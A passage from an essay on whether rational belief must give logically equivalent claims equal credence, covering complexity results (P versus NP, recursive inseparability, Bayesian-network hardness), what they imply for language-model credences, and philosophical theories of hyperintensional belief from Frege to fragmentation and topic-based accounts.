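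More surprisingly, coherence can take little computation. A reasoner can fix one assignment in advance, such as the one that makes every letter false, and give each formula a credence of 1 if it is true on that assignment and 0 if it isn't. Every tautology gets 1, and two formulas that exclude each other never both get 1, so the axioms hold. But this reasoner resembles the forecaster who was certain of one detailed story about the bridge, and it can't learn anything.

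A reasoner can do better by averaging over *k* fixed assignments, so that its credence in a formula is the share of them that make it true. These credences are coherent, because an average of coherent functions is coherent, and they are still fast to compute for moderate *k*. With 10,000 randomly chosen assignments, the credence will usually be within about 0.01 of the share among all assignments. But this method handles formulas that few assignments satisfy poorly. For 100 letters there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, so even a million of them cover fewer than one in 10²⁴, and a formula that is true on only one assignment will almost certainly get a credence of 0.

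Learning makes this worse. Each independent yes-or-no fact rules out about half of the chosen assignments, so if the reasoner starts with a million, only one is left after about 20 facts, and the reasoner is again certain of a single assignment. After a few more facts there will probably be none left, and the reasoner will have no way to update.

| Credence in a formula with *n* letters | Coherent | Open-minded | Fast |
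|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, whatever the formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 or 0, by one fixed assignment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of *k* fixed assignments that make it true | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of all 2ⁿ assignments that make it true, by trying each | Yes | Yes | No |

The last function in the table is the sensible one for someone with no information about the letters. For 100 letters, a computer trying a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

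### Where P versus NP stands

If P ≠ NP, no credence function can be coherent, open-minded and fast. Nobody has published a proof that P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as open on December 3, 2026, and said that researchers generally think the two classes differ.

In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to decide satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of letters, even when each clause has at most three letters. If the hypothesis had been true, computing exact credences that are coherent and open-minded would also have taken exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. Dividing that count by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of letters, gives exactly the credence in the last row of the table.

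The saving is only theoretical so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that a similar algorithm from OpenAI tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in which the variables range over numbers such as fractions instead of true and false. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result and raising it to 96% after the November one. Because P ≠ NP is a mathematical claim, a coherent credence in it must be 0 or 1 on the widest reading of axiom 2. All three of Aaronson's credences violate the axioms, but revising them this way in response to related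 theorems looks like good judgement.

Even a proof that P = NP might not help real reasoners because, as Basu and Sabin point out, it wouldn't necessarily provide a method fast enough to use. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some formulas, but which ones depends on the method, so a formula that looks hard may not be. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives the example of a formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes, at most one to a hole. People see at once that this is impossible, but the satisfiability programs of the time would take an exponential number of steps, trying one arrangement after another.

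### The arithmetic proof

A stronger result holds for arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it, and refutable if they prove its negation. Assuming the axioms are consistent, no sentence is both, though some are neither. No computable function is coherent and gives a credence of 1 to every theorem.

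The reason is that the theorems and the refutable sentences are *recursively inseparable*: no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, even if it may answer anything it likes to the rest. To see why, suppose there were such a program, called Sorter. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which works as follows:

1. It constructs the sentence S, "Contrary outputs 0". (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.)
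2. It runs Sorter on S.
3. It outputs 1 if Sorter answers "yes", and 0 if Sorter answers "no".

Contrary always finishes, because Sorter does. Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes, because a proof can follow the computation step by step. So if Sorter answers "yes", Contrary outputs 1, which makes S refutable, and Sorter should have answered "no". If Sorter answers "no", Contrary outputs 0, which makes S a theorem, and Sorter should have answered "yes". Either way Sorter gets S wrong, so no such program can exist.

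Suppose a program could compute coherent credences that gave every theorem 1. Every refutable sentence would then get 0. By answering "yes" when the credence was above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, we could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

This proof is much harder to get around than the one about satisfiability. It doesn't assume open-mindedness. Fixing one assignment fails too, because choosing a truth value for every sentence of arithmetic, consistently with the axioms, would already separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) describes a procedure for assigning probabilities to sentences one at a time in a similarly rich logic, but notes that it isn't an algorithm, since no program can decide which sentences are satisfiable. Rounding doesn't help either, because no program can even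 put every theorem above 0.5 and every refutable sentence below it.

Requiring a program to give provably equivalent sentences of arithmetic the same credence is enough to make it exactly as confident that 2 + 2 = 5 as that 2 + 2 = 4. Every theorem is provably equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4", and every refutable sentence to "2 + 2 = 5". If the program gave those two sentences different credences, its credences would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

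A program can approach coherent credences if it never has to stop. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) construct a coherent function that gives every theorem 1 and that a program can compute in the limit. For each sentence, the program keeps issuing estimates that approach the right value. But no one knows at any finite stage how close the latest estimate is, or whether it is too high or too low. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) note that such a program could give a theorem any credence until it found a proof. They liken a coherent distribution to the state a reasoner might reach after thinking forever.

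Mercier and colleagues also consider the more demanding axioms of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which give a credence of 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including those that Peano arithmetic can't prove. No bounded reasoner can arrive at those credences, even in the limit. A formula of arithmetic that defined them would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists.

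### Settling for nearly right

Even approximate credences can be hard to compute. Much of the research on this concerns Bayesian networks, which compactly describe coherent credences over many related claims. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is also NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so improving on that trivial guarantee by any fixed amount is, in the worst case, as hard as satisfiability.

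A small construction shows how this can happen. Take a formula F, add a new letter Z, and treat all assignments as equally likely. Then suppose the reasoner learns that one of two things is true:

- Z is true and so is F.
- Z is false and every letter in F is true.

If *m* assignments satisfy F, then *m* of the remaining possibilities make Z true and one makes it false. The credence in Z should now be

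*m* / (*m* + 1),

which is 0 if F is unsatisfiable and at least 0.5 if it is satisfiable. An estimate that is off by 0.2 would still reveal which. To cope with worse estimates, add seven more letters that are free to vary when Z is true and fixed when it is false. The credence in Z is then either 0 or at least 128/129, so even an error of 0.49 wouldn't hide the answer.

These results apply to a reasoner whose starting credences are given, since one who could choose any coherent credences could still pick a single fixed assignment. The problem would also be easy without the evidence, because a random sample of assignments estimates most shares well. The difficulty comes from updating on something improbable, which also rules out every assignment in the fixed sample of a million. In 1997 Dagum and Luby gave an efficient randomised method for networks without extreme conditional probabilities,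 but networks that encode logical formulas have many of them.

Deciding whether somebody else's list of credences in formulas is coherent is also hard. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) calls this problem probabilistic satisfiability. According to *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025), deciding whether a set of statements about probabilities can hold together is NP-complete. When the statements may also include products of probabilities, which are needed to express conditional probabilities, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Testers avoid this difficulty by choosing questions whose logical relations they know in advance, such as a claim and its negation, or the neighbouring ranges of stock returns that Andrews and Sarkar used.

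### What this means for language models

The computation in one pass through a language model's layers grows only polynomially with the length of the prompt. Token probabilities of assent and the outputs of ordinary probes can therefore be computed in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP they can't be both coherent and open-minded about all formulas. They are never strictly coherent anyway. The function σ in a logistic probe never reaches 0 or 1, for example, so the probe never assigns probability 1 to "A or not-A". That error is too small to matter, so the important results for language models are those that still hold when coherence is only approximate.

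A model can work out more when it writes out its reasoning, because each new token brings another pass through the layers. If it must say immediately whether 1,022,117 is prime, it has only one pass, but if it reasons first, it can divide the number by each of the 169 primes up to its square root. A model with access to a computer can run a primality test on a number hundreds of digits long. So a model may easily connect two formulations after reasoning, even if it can't connect them in a single pass.

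Reasoning before answering extends the limit but doesn't remove it. If the length of the reasoning grows only polynomially with the length of the question, the whole process still runs in polynomial time, and the satisfiability result still applies. At one assignment per token, a million tokens of reasoning would check fewer than one in 10²⁴ of the truth assignments for 100 sentence letters. The arithmetic result applies to reasoning of any length, provided the model always eventually stops and answers.

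These theorems are relevant to real models, even though they concern questions of unlimited length and a real model accepts only so many tokens. A lookup table could in principle hold a coherent answer to every question in a finite set, but it would be impractically large. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* makes the same point about a table that could pass for a person in conversation, which wouldn't fit in the observable universe. A model that has to work out its answers needs a general method, and the theorems are about general methods.

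### What the proofs do not excuse

The proofs show that every bounded reasoner with useful credences must treat some equivalent claims differently, but not that it must do so for any particular pair. Many kinds of rewording are easy to handle without error. Before computing a credence, a program can put the question into a standard form by ignoring capitals, replacing each word with a fixed synonym and listing the parts of a conjunction in alphabetical order. Any two questions with the same standard form then get the same credence, however poor the method for computing it. For negations, the program can remove the "not", compute a credence for the remaining question and subtract it from 1.

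Even a rule that a reasoner must never change its credence across an easily recognised step is too strong. A chain of easy steps, such as swapping the two sides of an "and" or multiplying out a bracket, connects any two equivalent formulas. A reasoner that kept the same credence at every easy step would therefore be fully invariant, giving all equivalent formulas the same credence. If P ≠ NP, a fast reasoner that can tell satisfiable formulas from contradictions must change its credence at some easy step. Standard forms avoid the problem because they cover only some of the steps. For example, a standard form can put the parts of a conjunction in order without multiplying out any brackets.

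The slips can be small, though. If 1,000 steps connect a contradiction with a credence of 0 to another formula with a credence of 0.5, at least one step must change the credence by 0.0005 or more, but the argument doesn't imply that any single step changes it by several percentage points.

Baldi and Hosni measure how easy an inference is by counting how many times a reasoner must split a question into cases, one split nested inside another. Someone told that Oslo is wet and Bergen is windy can infer either fact without splitting. The puzzle about Jack and Anne needs one split, on whether Anne is married. Deduction is tractable under any fixed limit on the depth of splitting, and raising the limit brings it closer to full classical logic. Their measure doesn't settle how much depth we should expect of a given reasoner, or whether full coherence can be a norm for reasoners that can't reach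 it. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require credences to converge over time on equivalences that a fast program can identify, an approach that logical induction develops further.

On any such measure, turning "reach four figures" into "at least 1,000" is an easy step that requires no search through cases or long proof. If the gap between Gemini's two answers persisted over repeated runs, limits on computation would not explain it.

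## Theories on which belief distinguishes equivalent claims

A believer might treat equivalent claims differently because its computation is limited. Another possible reason is that equivalent claims are different things to believe, so even a believer with unlimited computing power could accept one and doubt the other without making a mistake. Philosophers have argued about this since Gottlob Frege raised the problem in 1892.

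### Extensional, intensional and hyperintensional

"Not" is **extensional**, because the truth of "not A" depends only on whether A is true. "It is not true that grass is green" is false, and it stays false if we replace "grass is green" with any other true claim.

The word "necessarily" is **intensional**, which means that whether a claim is necessary depends on its intension, the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. Being true isn't enough to make a claim necessary. "2 + 2 = 4" and "grass is green" are both true, but only the first is necessary. Equivalent claims have the same intension, so if one is necessary, the other is too.

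Belief appears to be **hyperintensional**, meaning that a person can believe one claim without believing an equivalent one. To adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can believe that 75 × 12 = 900 without believing Fermat's Last Theorem, though both are true in every possible world.

Not everyone accepts this appearance. In a debate in Oxford, Fine and Williamson (2026) discussed intensionalism, the view that there are "no distinctions in reality without a modal distinction", meaning a difference in what is possible or necessary. If intensionalism is also right about what we believe, then 75 × 12 = 900 and Fermat's Last Theorem are the same belief described in two ways.

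### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus" is a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" is a name for the morning star, and both are Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was an astronomical discovery. If each name does nothing except refer to Venus, it is hard to see how the second sentence could be more informative than the first.

Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a referent. The sense is a way of presenting the referent, for example, as the bright body visible after sunset. On his view, what we believe is made up of senses, so the two sentences express different beliefs.

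In the 1970s Saul Kripke persuaded many philosophers that ordinary names have no such senses. People can use the name "Gödel" competently while knowing only that he was a famous mathematician, which doesn't single him out. The alternative view, direct reference, holds that a name contributes only its referent to a sentence's content. On this view, anyone who believes that Hesperus is Hesperus also believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus, whatever they might say when asked.

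Kripke also noticed that the puzzle arises for synonyms. "Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same shrub. Williamson, in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*, imagines Penny, who learned "furze" from plants with yellow flowers and "gorse" from plants that weren't in flower. She understands both words by normal standards, but she agrees that furze has yellow flowers and not that gorse does. The meaning of a sentence depends on what its words mean and how they fit together, so "Penny believes that furze has yellow flowers" and "Penny believes that gorse has yellow flowers" should mean the same. If they do, they can't differ in truth, even though Penny seems to believe only that furze has yellow flowers.

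### Two credences about one person

Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, restates the puzzle in terms of credences. Utterson, a character from *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, doesn't know that Jekyll and Hyde are the same man. He knows that Jekyll has a property P, and that one in ten people with P have schizophrenia. He also knows that nine in ten people who have both P and another property, Q, have it. Then he sees that Hyde has Q. The argument runs:

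1. What we believe about a thing depends only on which thing it is and what we ascribe to it. So "Jekyll has Q" and "Hyde has Q" are the same thing to believe.
2. On learning E, someone should change their credence in H to what their credence in H given E was before.
3. Utterson's credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and it is 0.9 given that Jekyll has Q.
4. Utterson learns that Hyde has Q.

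It follows that Utterson should now be 90% confident that Jekyll has schizophrenia. But he has no evidence connecting the two men, so he has no reason to raise his credence. Chalmers rejects the first premise.

A second case comes from literary detective work. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote witty letters to newspapers in northern California, and many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. The English professor Don Foster compared the texts and concluded that the author was a little-known poet, Tom Hawkins. Suppose that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, and that the evidence he found had a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins was the author and 0.01 if Pynchon was. His credence in Hawkins should then become

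(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

This looks like good reasoning. But if Tinasky was Hawkins, the first premise implies that believing "Tinasky is Hawkins" is the same as believing "Hawkins is Hawkins". Foster was certain from the start that Hawkins is Hawkins, so he should have had nothing to find out.

A defender of the premise could say that Foster, like someone who hasn't checked a difficult proof, lacks the certainty about necessary truths that coherence demands. But Chalmers points out that Foster could be a perfect reasoner and still not know who wrote the letters. The demand would also be absurdly strong. For any true claim, we can introduce "Fred" as a name for its truth value. "Fred is the value *true*" is then a necessary identity, so a believer certain of every necessary identity would have to know everything, leaving no uncertainty for probability theory to describe.

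### Guises and senses

If credences don't attach to claims about things as such, they must attach to something else. One candidate is a guise, a way of thinking about a claim, such as the sentence one uses for it. Foster could have a credence of 1 in a claim under the guise "Hawkins is Hawkins" and 0.5 in the same claim under "Tinasky is Hawkins". Chalmers objects to giving each guise its own set of credences, because probability theory has no rule for how evidence under one guise should affect credences under another. We could instead have a single set of credences in guise-claim pairs. But those pairs are finer-grained than truth conditions, which concedes Frege's point.

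Sentences can't always serve as guises either. Suppose Fred is in a hall of mirrors with three red balls and hundreds of reflections. He sees a ball in a mirror on his left and a ball in a mirror on his right, and wonders whether they are the same ball. His credence that they are should be about a third, though he has no names for them and needn't put the thought into words.

Chalmers proposes a version of Frege's senses that fits probability theory. It uses *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with one person and one time marked as "me" and "now". The marks are needed because someone could know every objective fact about a symmetrical universe and still not know which of two identical twins they were.

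The **primary intension** of a claim A is the set of centred worlds *W* for which

pr(A | *W*) = 1,

where pr(A | *W*) is the credence it would be rational to have in A on accepting a complete description of *W*. The description mustn't use ordinary names. If it traced the letters to a man called Hawkins who wrote certain poems, Foster could work out that Tinasky was Hawkins. If it traced them to the author of *Gravity's Rainbow*, he could work out that she wasn't. "Tinasky is Hawkins" therefore separates some centred worlds from others, and Foster can divide his credence between them. "Hawkins is Hawkins" holds in all of them.

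This approach keeps the axioms of probability and changes only the possibilities they apply to. It relies on a substantial assumption, which Chalmers calls scrutability, that a complete enough description in neutral vocabulary would settle every truth. The definition also depends on what it would be rational to conclude from a description far too long for anyone to read. For a reasoner who could use such a description, A and not-not-A hold in the same centred worlds, and every mathematical truth holds in all of them. So primary intensions can justify ignorance about who someone is, but not a mistake in logic or uncertainty about whether 1,022,117 is prime.

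### The charge of overfitting

Williamson questions the judgments that make belief look hyperintensional. We usually work out what people believe by the rule of thumb that they believe a claim if and only if they assent to a sentence that expresses it. The rule is useful but fallible. Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who assents to "Londres est jolie" and later, living in London without realising that it is the same city, assents to "London is not pretty". The rule implies that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, though he has reasoned perfectly well. If the rule can be wrong about Pierre, it may also be wrong in implying that Penny doesn't believe that gorse has yellow flowers.

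Betting is as sensitive to wording as assent is. Penny might bet on "furze has yellow flowers" but refuse the same bet on "gorse has yellow flowers".

In statistics, overfitting means adding parameters to a model until it matches the errors in the data along with the pattern, which usually makes it worse at predicting new data. Williamson thinks philosophers do this when they make contents finer to accommodate each apparent counterexample. Standard probability theory assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, which behave like intensions, and it owes much of its power to that simple structure. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson holds that guises are needed to explain rational inference, but that they work like correction terms applied to the model, not as part of it.

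Coarse contents also help us follow a belief over time. After midnight, a shipwrecked sailor who keeps track of the date should have the same credence in "today is my birthday" as he had in "tomorrow is my birthday" the day before. If credences stayed with sentences, he would wrongly carry over yesterday's credence in "today is my birthday".

The simpler view is harder to apply to credences. We can say that Penny believes a claim if she believes it under at least one guise, but the same rule for credences would give her two different numbers for one claim, which the probability axioms forbid. Williamson accepts that it is unclear how to settle on one number, and that credences in coarse contents have only an indirect connection with what people say. He suggests describing Penny's point of view by adding artificial "pseudo-worlds" in which furze isn't gorse. The calculation then looks much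 like one using primary intensions. The two sides still disagree about what Penny believes, but neither thinks that her unequal answers come from bad reasoning.

Francesco Berto, who defends finer contents, replies in *Saying the Same Thing* (2025) that one can produce any number of pairs of equivalent sentences that say different things, and that guises don't explain these pairs because differences in guise make no relevant cognitive difference here. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" are equally short, familiar and obvious. A competent speaker accepts both but wouldn't think that they say the same thing, since only one is about the number 3. On this view, a theory that ignored such a stable distinction would underfit the data.

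That is a good reason to think that sentences can differ in content even when they have the same truth conditions. It is a weaker reason to allow unequal credences, because anyone who understands these two sentences should be certain of both.

### Impossible worlds

Another approach adds impossible worlds, such as worlds where 1,022,117 is prime. A person's credence in a claim is the total weight they give to the worlds where it is true, so someone can have a credence of 0.32 in "1,022,117 is prime" by giving those worlds a total weight of 0.32. Equivalent claims can be true in different impossible worlds, so they can have different credences.

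With no limit on which worlds to include, this approach can represent any set of credences. One world might make "Oslo is wet and Bergen is windy" true and "Bergen is windy and Oslo is wet" false. Williamson objects in his symposium contribution that the meaning of a compound sentence then no longer depends on the meanings of its parts. The theorist has to stipulate what is true in each world sentence by sentence, which gives the model an enormous number of adjustable parameters.

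The natural remedy is to exclude worlds with obvious contradictions, so that the believer can miss difficult consequences but not easy ones. In 2013 the philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring showed that this tends to bring back logical omniscience. Suppose that every world is complete, meaning that each sentence or its negation is true in it, and that in one of these worlds some premises are true but one of their logical consequences is false.

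1. Write out a proof of the consequence from the premises in small, obvious steps.
2. The premises are true in this world and the last line isn't, so there must be a first line that isn't true.
3. Because the world is complete, the negation of that line is true.
4. The line follows by one obvious step from earlier lines, all of which are true in this world. So the world contains an obvious contradiction.

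We have to exclude that world and, by the same argument, every other complete world that breaks a law of logic. Only logically possible worlds remain, and a believer whose credences are spread over only those is logically omniscient.

One solution is to allow incomplete worlds, where A and "if A then B" can both be true while B is undecided. But then the weights of the worlds where B is true and those where B is false needn't add up to 1, so the believer's credences in B and not-B may not either.

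Another option is to keep the worlds with obvious contradictions but give each contradiction very little weight. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and the believer spreads credence evenly over 1,000 worlds, each of which goes wrong at a different step and makes every later line false. Each step fails in only 0.1% of the worlds, but the conclusion is false in all of them. This plausibly describes how someone could fail to see that a long proof's conclusion is true without making a glaring mistake at any step. It leaves open how large an error a rational believer may make at a single step.

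Bjerring's argument applies only to logic. A world in which Tinasky isn't Hawkins needn't contain any logical contradiction, obvious or otherwise, so a theory can exclude contradictory worlds and still allow for Foster's uncertainty.

### Truth conditions plus subject matter

Berto (2022), in *Topics of Thought*, develops an account with Peter Hawke and Aybüke Özgün on which what we believe has two parts: the set of worlds where it is true, and its topic, or what it is about. In the simplest version, someone believes A exactly when two conditions hold:

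- A is true in every world that the person's information leaves open.
- The person grasps everything that A is about.

The words "and", "or" and "not" add nothing to a sentence's topic. "Jane is a lawyer" and "Jane is not a lawyer" have the same topic, and the topic of "A and B" combines the topics of A and B.

Bjerring and Skipper illustrate the account in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality* with the claim that apples are red. Someone can believe this without believing that either apples are red or Martians are hiding behind the International Space Station, even though the longer claim follows, because they may never have thought about Martians. But anyone who believes that apples are red *and* Martians are hiding there must believe that apples are red, because the shorter claim adds no new topic.

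The account makes some intuitive distinctions, but it treats belief as far more logical than it is. Any equivalent of a claim A built using only A, "and", "or" and "not" has the same truth conditions and topic as A, however long it is. Bjerring and Skipper point out that, on this account, anyone who believes A must therefore believe the equivalent, even if nobody could work out that the two are equivalent. The same holds for any two equivalent formulas built from the same letters. So if P ≠ NP, the satisfiability proof applies here too, and no fast reasoner with open-minded credences can meet the requirement.

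Names also cause trouble for this account. Cicero and Tully were the same Roman, so on this account "Cicero was a great orator" and "Tully was a great orator" have the same topic. Someone who believes one must believe the other, even if they don't know that he had two names. Bjerring and Skipper suggest making topics depend on the believer's information, so that the sentences have different topics for anyone who doesn't know that Cicero is Tully, but Berto seems reluctant to do this.

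Rossi and Rosenkranz (2025), in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, find a stranger consequence. A trefoil knot is an overhand knot with its ends joined. It is *chiral*, meaning it can't be turned into its mirror image. This theorem of topology is not obvious. Someone may know that a shape is a trefoil without knowing that it is chiral, and the account allows for this because the person may not grasp chirality.

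Suppose someone knows only that the shape is a trefoil *or* chiral. Every trefoil is chiral, so this is true in exactly the worlds where the shape is chiral. Its topic also includes chirality, so both conditions hold and the account implies that this person knows the shape is chiral. They end up knowing more than the first person despite starting with less information and learning no topology. Rossi and Rosenkranz discuss knowledge, but the two conditions for belief give the same result.

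Adding impossible worlds helps if one of them contains a trefoil that isn't chiral. But Rossi and Rosenkranz see no guarantee that there will be a suitable world for every connection that isn't obvious. The theorist could add worlds until the model gave the right answers about what people know, but would then need those answers to build the model that was supposed to provide them.

The account also leaves little room for unequal credences. Someone who has never thought about Martians may have no credence in the claim about the apples and the Martians. But once they grasp both topics, only the truth conditions matter, and those are the same for equivalent claims. Asking for a probability brings the topic to the person's attention, so anyone who understands the question should give equivalent claims the same probability.

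### One believer with several bodies of belief

Robert Stalnaker instead kept contents coarse and proposed that a person can have several separate bodies of information, or fragments, and use different ones in different situations. Bjerring and Skipper quote his example of Ralph, who always gets from home to work without going wrong but can't give directions or draw a map of the route. Ralph can access the information to drive the route but not to explain it.

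David Lewis gave an example from his life in Princeton. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he hadn't used all three at once. When he noticed the conflict, he corrected it.

Fragmentation extends easily to credences. One fragment might give the bridge a 40% chance of opening on time and another 45%. Each could be coherent by itself, though a bettor who used one and then the other could accept bets that together guarantee a loss (a Dutch book). Within a fragment, equivalent claims have the same credence, so different answers to two wordings of a claim would mean that the wordings activated different fragments. The same wording could also get different answers in different tasks, as when Ralph drives the route but can't describe it. A theory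 based on differences in content alone wouldn't predict that.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by describing a person's mind with a table of what information is available to them for each purpose. Someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may agree immediately that "dreamt" is one. They can use the information to answer one question but not the other, so simply saying that they have it or lack it would be misleading.

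Elga and Rayo also use fragments to describe reasoning. As someone's attention moves, a new batch of obvious logical facts becomes available to them, and they can weigh the benefit of thinking further against the effort it takes. On their theory, rationality requires people to be competent at logic and often to bring their fragments together, but it doesn't require logical omniscience.

Mathematical belief is still hard to explain if contents are intensions, because every fragment then contains Fermat's Last Theorem. Stalnaker's solution was that people who seem to doubt a theorem are really unsure what the sentence means. Bjerring and Skipper find this hard to accept for someone who has studied logic, knows exactly what "and" and "not" mean, and still can't tell that two long formulas are equivalent. Perhaps the person's knowledge of "and" is in one fragment and their knowledge of "not"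 in another, but it's unclear why it would be split up that way.

### Belief relative to a question

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek treat belief as relative to a question. A question sorts possible worlds into groups, one for each answer. Believing something relative to a question means ruling out some of its answers.

In Stalnaker's example, William III believed that England could avoid war with France, but it would be odd to say that he believed England could avoid *nuclear* war with France, although the second claim follows from the first. To simplify, suppose that the only possibilities are peace, conventional war and nuclear war. The question "Will there be a war?" separates peace from war but groups the two kinds of war together. The claim "there will be no nuclear war" distinguishes between the two kinds, so it isn't an answer to William's question. He could believe in peace and have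 no view about nuclear war, because he had never considered a question that distinguished it from conventional war.

Equivalent claims are true in the same possible worlds, so they answer the same questions. Rewording a claim can change the response only if it leads the believer to consider a different question. Swapping the two sides of "A and B" or adding a double negation shouldn't do that, but rewriting "A" as "A and (B or not-B)" might, because it introduces B.

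Even then, Hoek limits how far the responses may differ. He holds that someone who believes an answer to a large question must also believe the answers it implies to the smaller questions it contains. A person who has considered A and B together and concluded that A is true must therefore accept A when asked about it alone. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone with a view about A may never have considered B. Hoek's account resembles the topic account and has the same difficulty with names and mathematics.

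### What can differ and what may rationally differ

A theory can describe how someone's beliefs about equivalent claims differ without showing that the difference is rational. Fragmentation helps to explain how Lewis had three beliefs that couldn't all be true, but there could still be something wrong with those beliefs, and Lewis himself evidently thought there was. Likewise, we can use impossible worlds to describe someone who changes their mind when we reverse the order of a conjunction, but that doesn't make the change reasonable.

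A logician may study an ideal agent who believes every consequence of its beliefs, but Berto warns against treating every such ideal as a standard for people. Someone who believes that it is raining has no duty to believe that either it is raining or there is life on the planet Kepler-442b. Working out endless consequences like this would waste time and memory. But while it is fine to have no opinion about a consequence, it is a mistake to have a conflicting one, such as being 90% sure that it is raining but only 60% sure that either it is raining or there is life on Kepler-442b.

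Foster and Penny are the clearest cases of people rationally treating equivalent claims differently, because they lack a fact that reasoning alone could not supply. A reasoner that knows what "four figures" means doesn't have that excuse for answering the two questions about the death toll in India and Pakistan inconsistently.

The table applies each account to a rational believer who understands both formulations, considers them together and gives each a numerical credence. "Yes" means the account allows the two credences to differ.

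| Account | "A and B", "B and A" | A, not-not-A | A, "A and (B or not-B)" | Two names for one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensions alone | No | No | No | No, though answers may differ under two guises |
| Claims paired with sentences as guises | Yes, unless we add a norm against it | Yes, unless we add a norm against it | Yes, unless we add a norm against it | Yes |
| Primary intensions | No | No | No | Yes |
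| Impossible worlds without limits | Yes, unless we add a norm against it | Yes, unless we add a norm against it | Yes, unless we add a norm against it | Yes |
| Complete worlds with no obvious contradictions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Truth conditions plus topic | No | No | No, though someone who has never considered B may have no credence in the second | No, unless topics depend on the believer's information |
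| Fragmentation | No, once both are in one fragment | No, once both are in one fragment | No, once both are in one fragment | Only as doubt about what the names refer to |
| Belief relative to a question | No | No | No, though someone who has never considered B may have no view on the larger question | Only as doubt about what the names refer to |

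## Norms that a bounded reasoner can meet

Under most of the theories of belief above, a rational person cannot give a probability of 0.40 to "Oslo is wet and Bergen is windy" and 0.45 to "Bergen is windy and Oslo is wet". Full coherence rules out that pair of probabilities, but it also rules out giving 0.32 to 1,022,117 being prime after ruling out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors. Someone who does this has reasoned well but stopped early. A workable norm should allow their 0.32 while still ruling out different probabilities for the same conjunction in a different order.

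### Whether "ought" implies "can"

The case against requiring coherence is that people ought to do only what they can do, and nobody can be certain of every logical truth, as coherence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says "Such a 'must' lacks a corresponding 'can'" about the demand that a finite agent believe infinitely many consequences.

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, replies that "ought" has two senses. In a thin sense it sets a standard. A juggler ought to keep the balls in the air, and one too clumsy to do so still falls short. In a thick sense it covers what we can hold people responsible for, and only this sense implies "can". Logical omniscience is required only in the thin sense. Smithies also points to people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. They can't give up the belief, but it is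 still irrational.

If we accept this reply, we can rank reasoners by their coherence without requiring them to be coherent. The philosopher David Christensen, whom Smithies quotes, says that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* describes this position, which requires logical omniscience only of an ideally rational person, as very popular among Bayesians.

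Richard Foley objected that knowing every empirical fact would be an ideal too, yet nobody thinks that ignorance of a distant fact makes us less rational. Christensen answers with an example. Kelly has seen a grizzly cub close by and knows how dangerous that is, but doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs mean danger but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. The example shows a difference between logic and fact, but it less clearly supports logical omniscience, because Kelly missed a single obvious step, and missing a proof of a thousand steps doesn't seem like the same failing on a larger scale.

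In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr argues that ideal and ordinary standards use the same ranking of beliefs and differ only in which limitations they hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. It is also true that, given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Similarly, a person ought to be certain of a theorem, but given that they haven't found a proof, they ought not to be certain of it. Carr also warns that getting closer to the ideal may not always be better.

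### Approximate coherence

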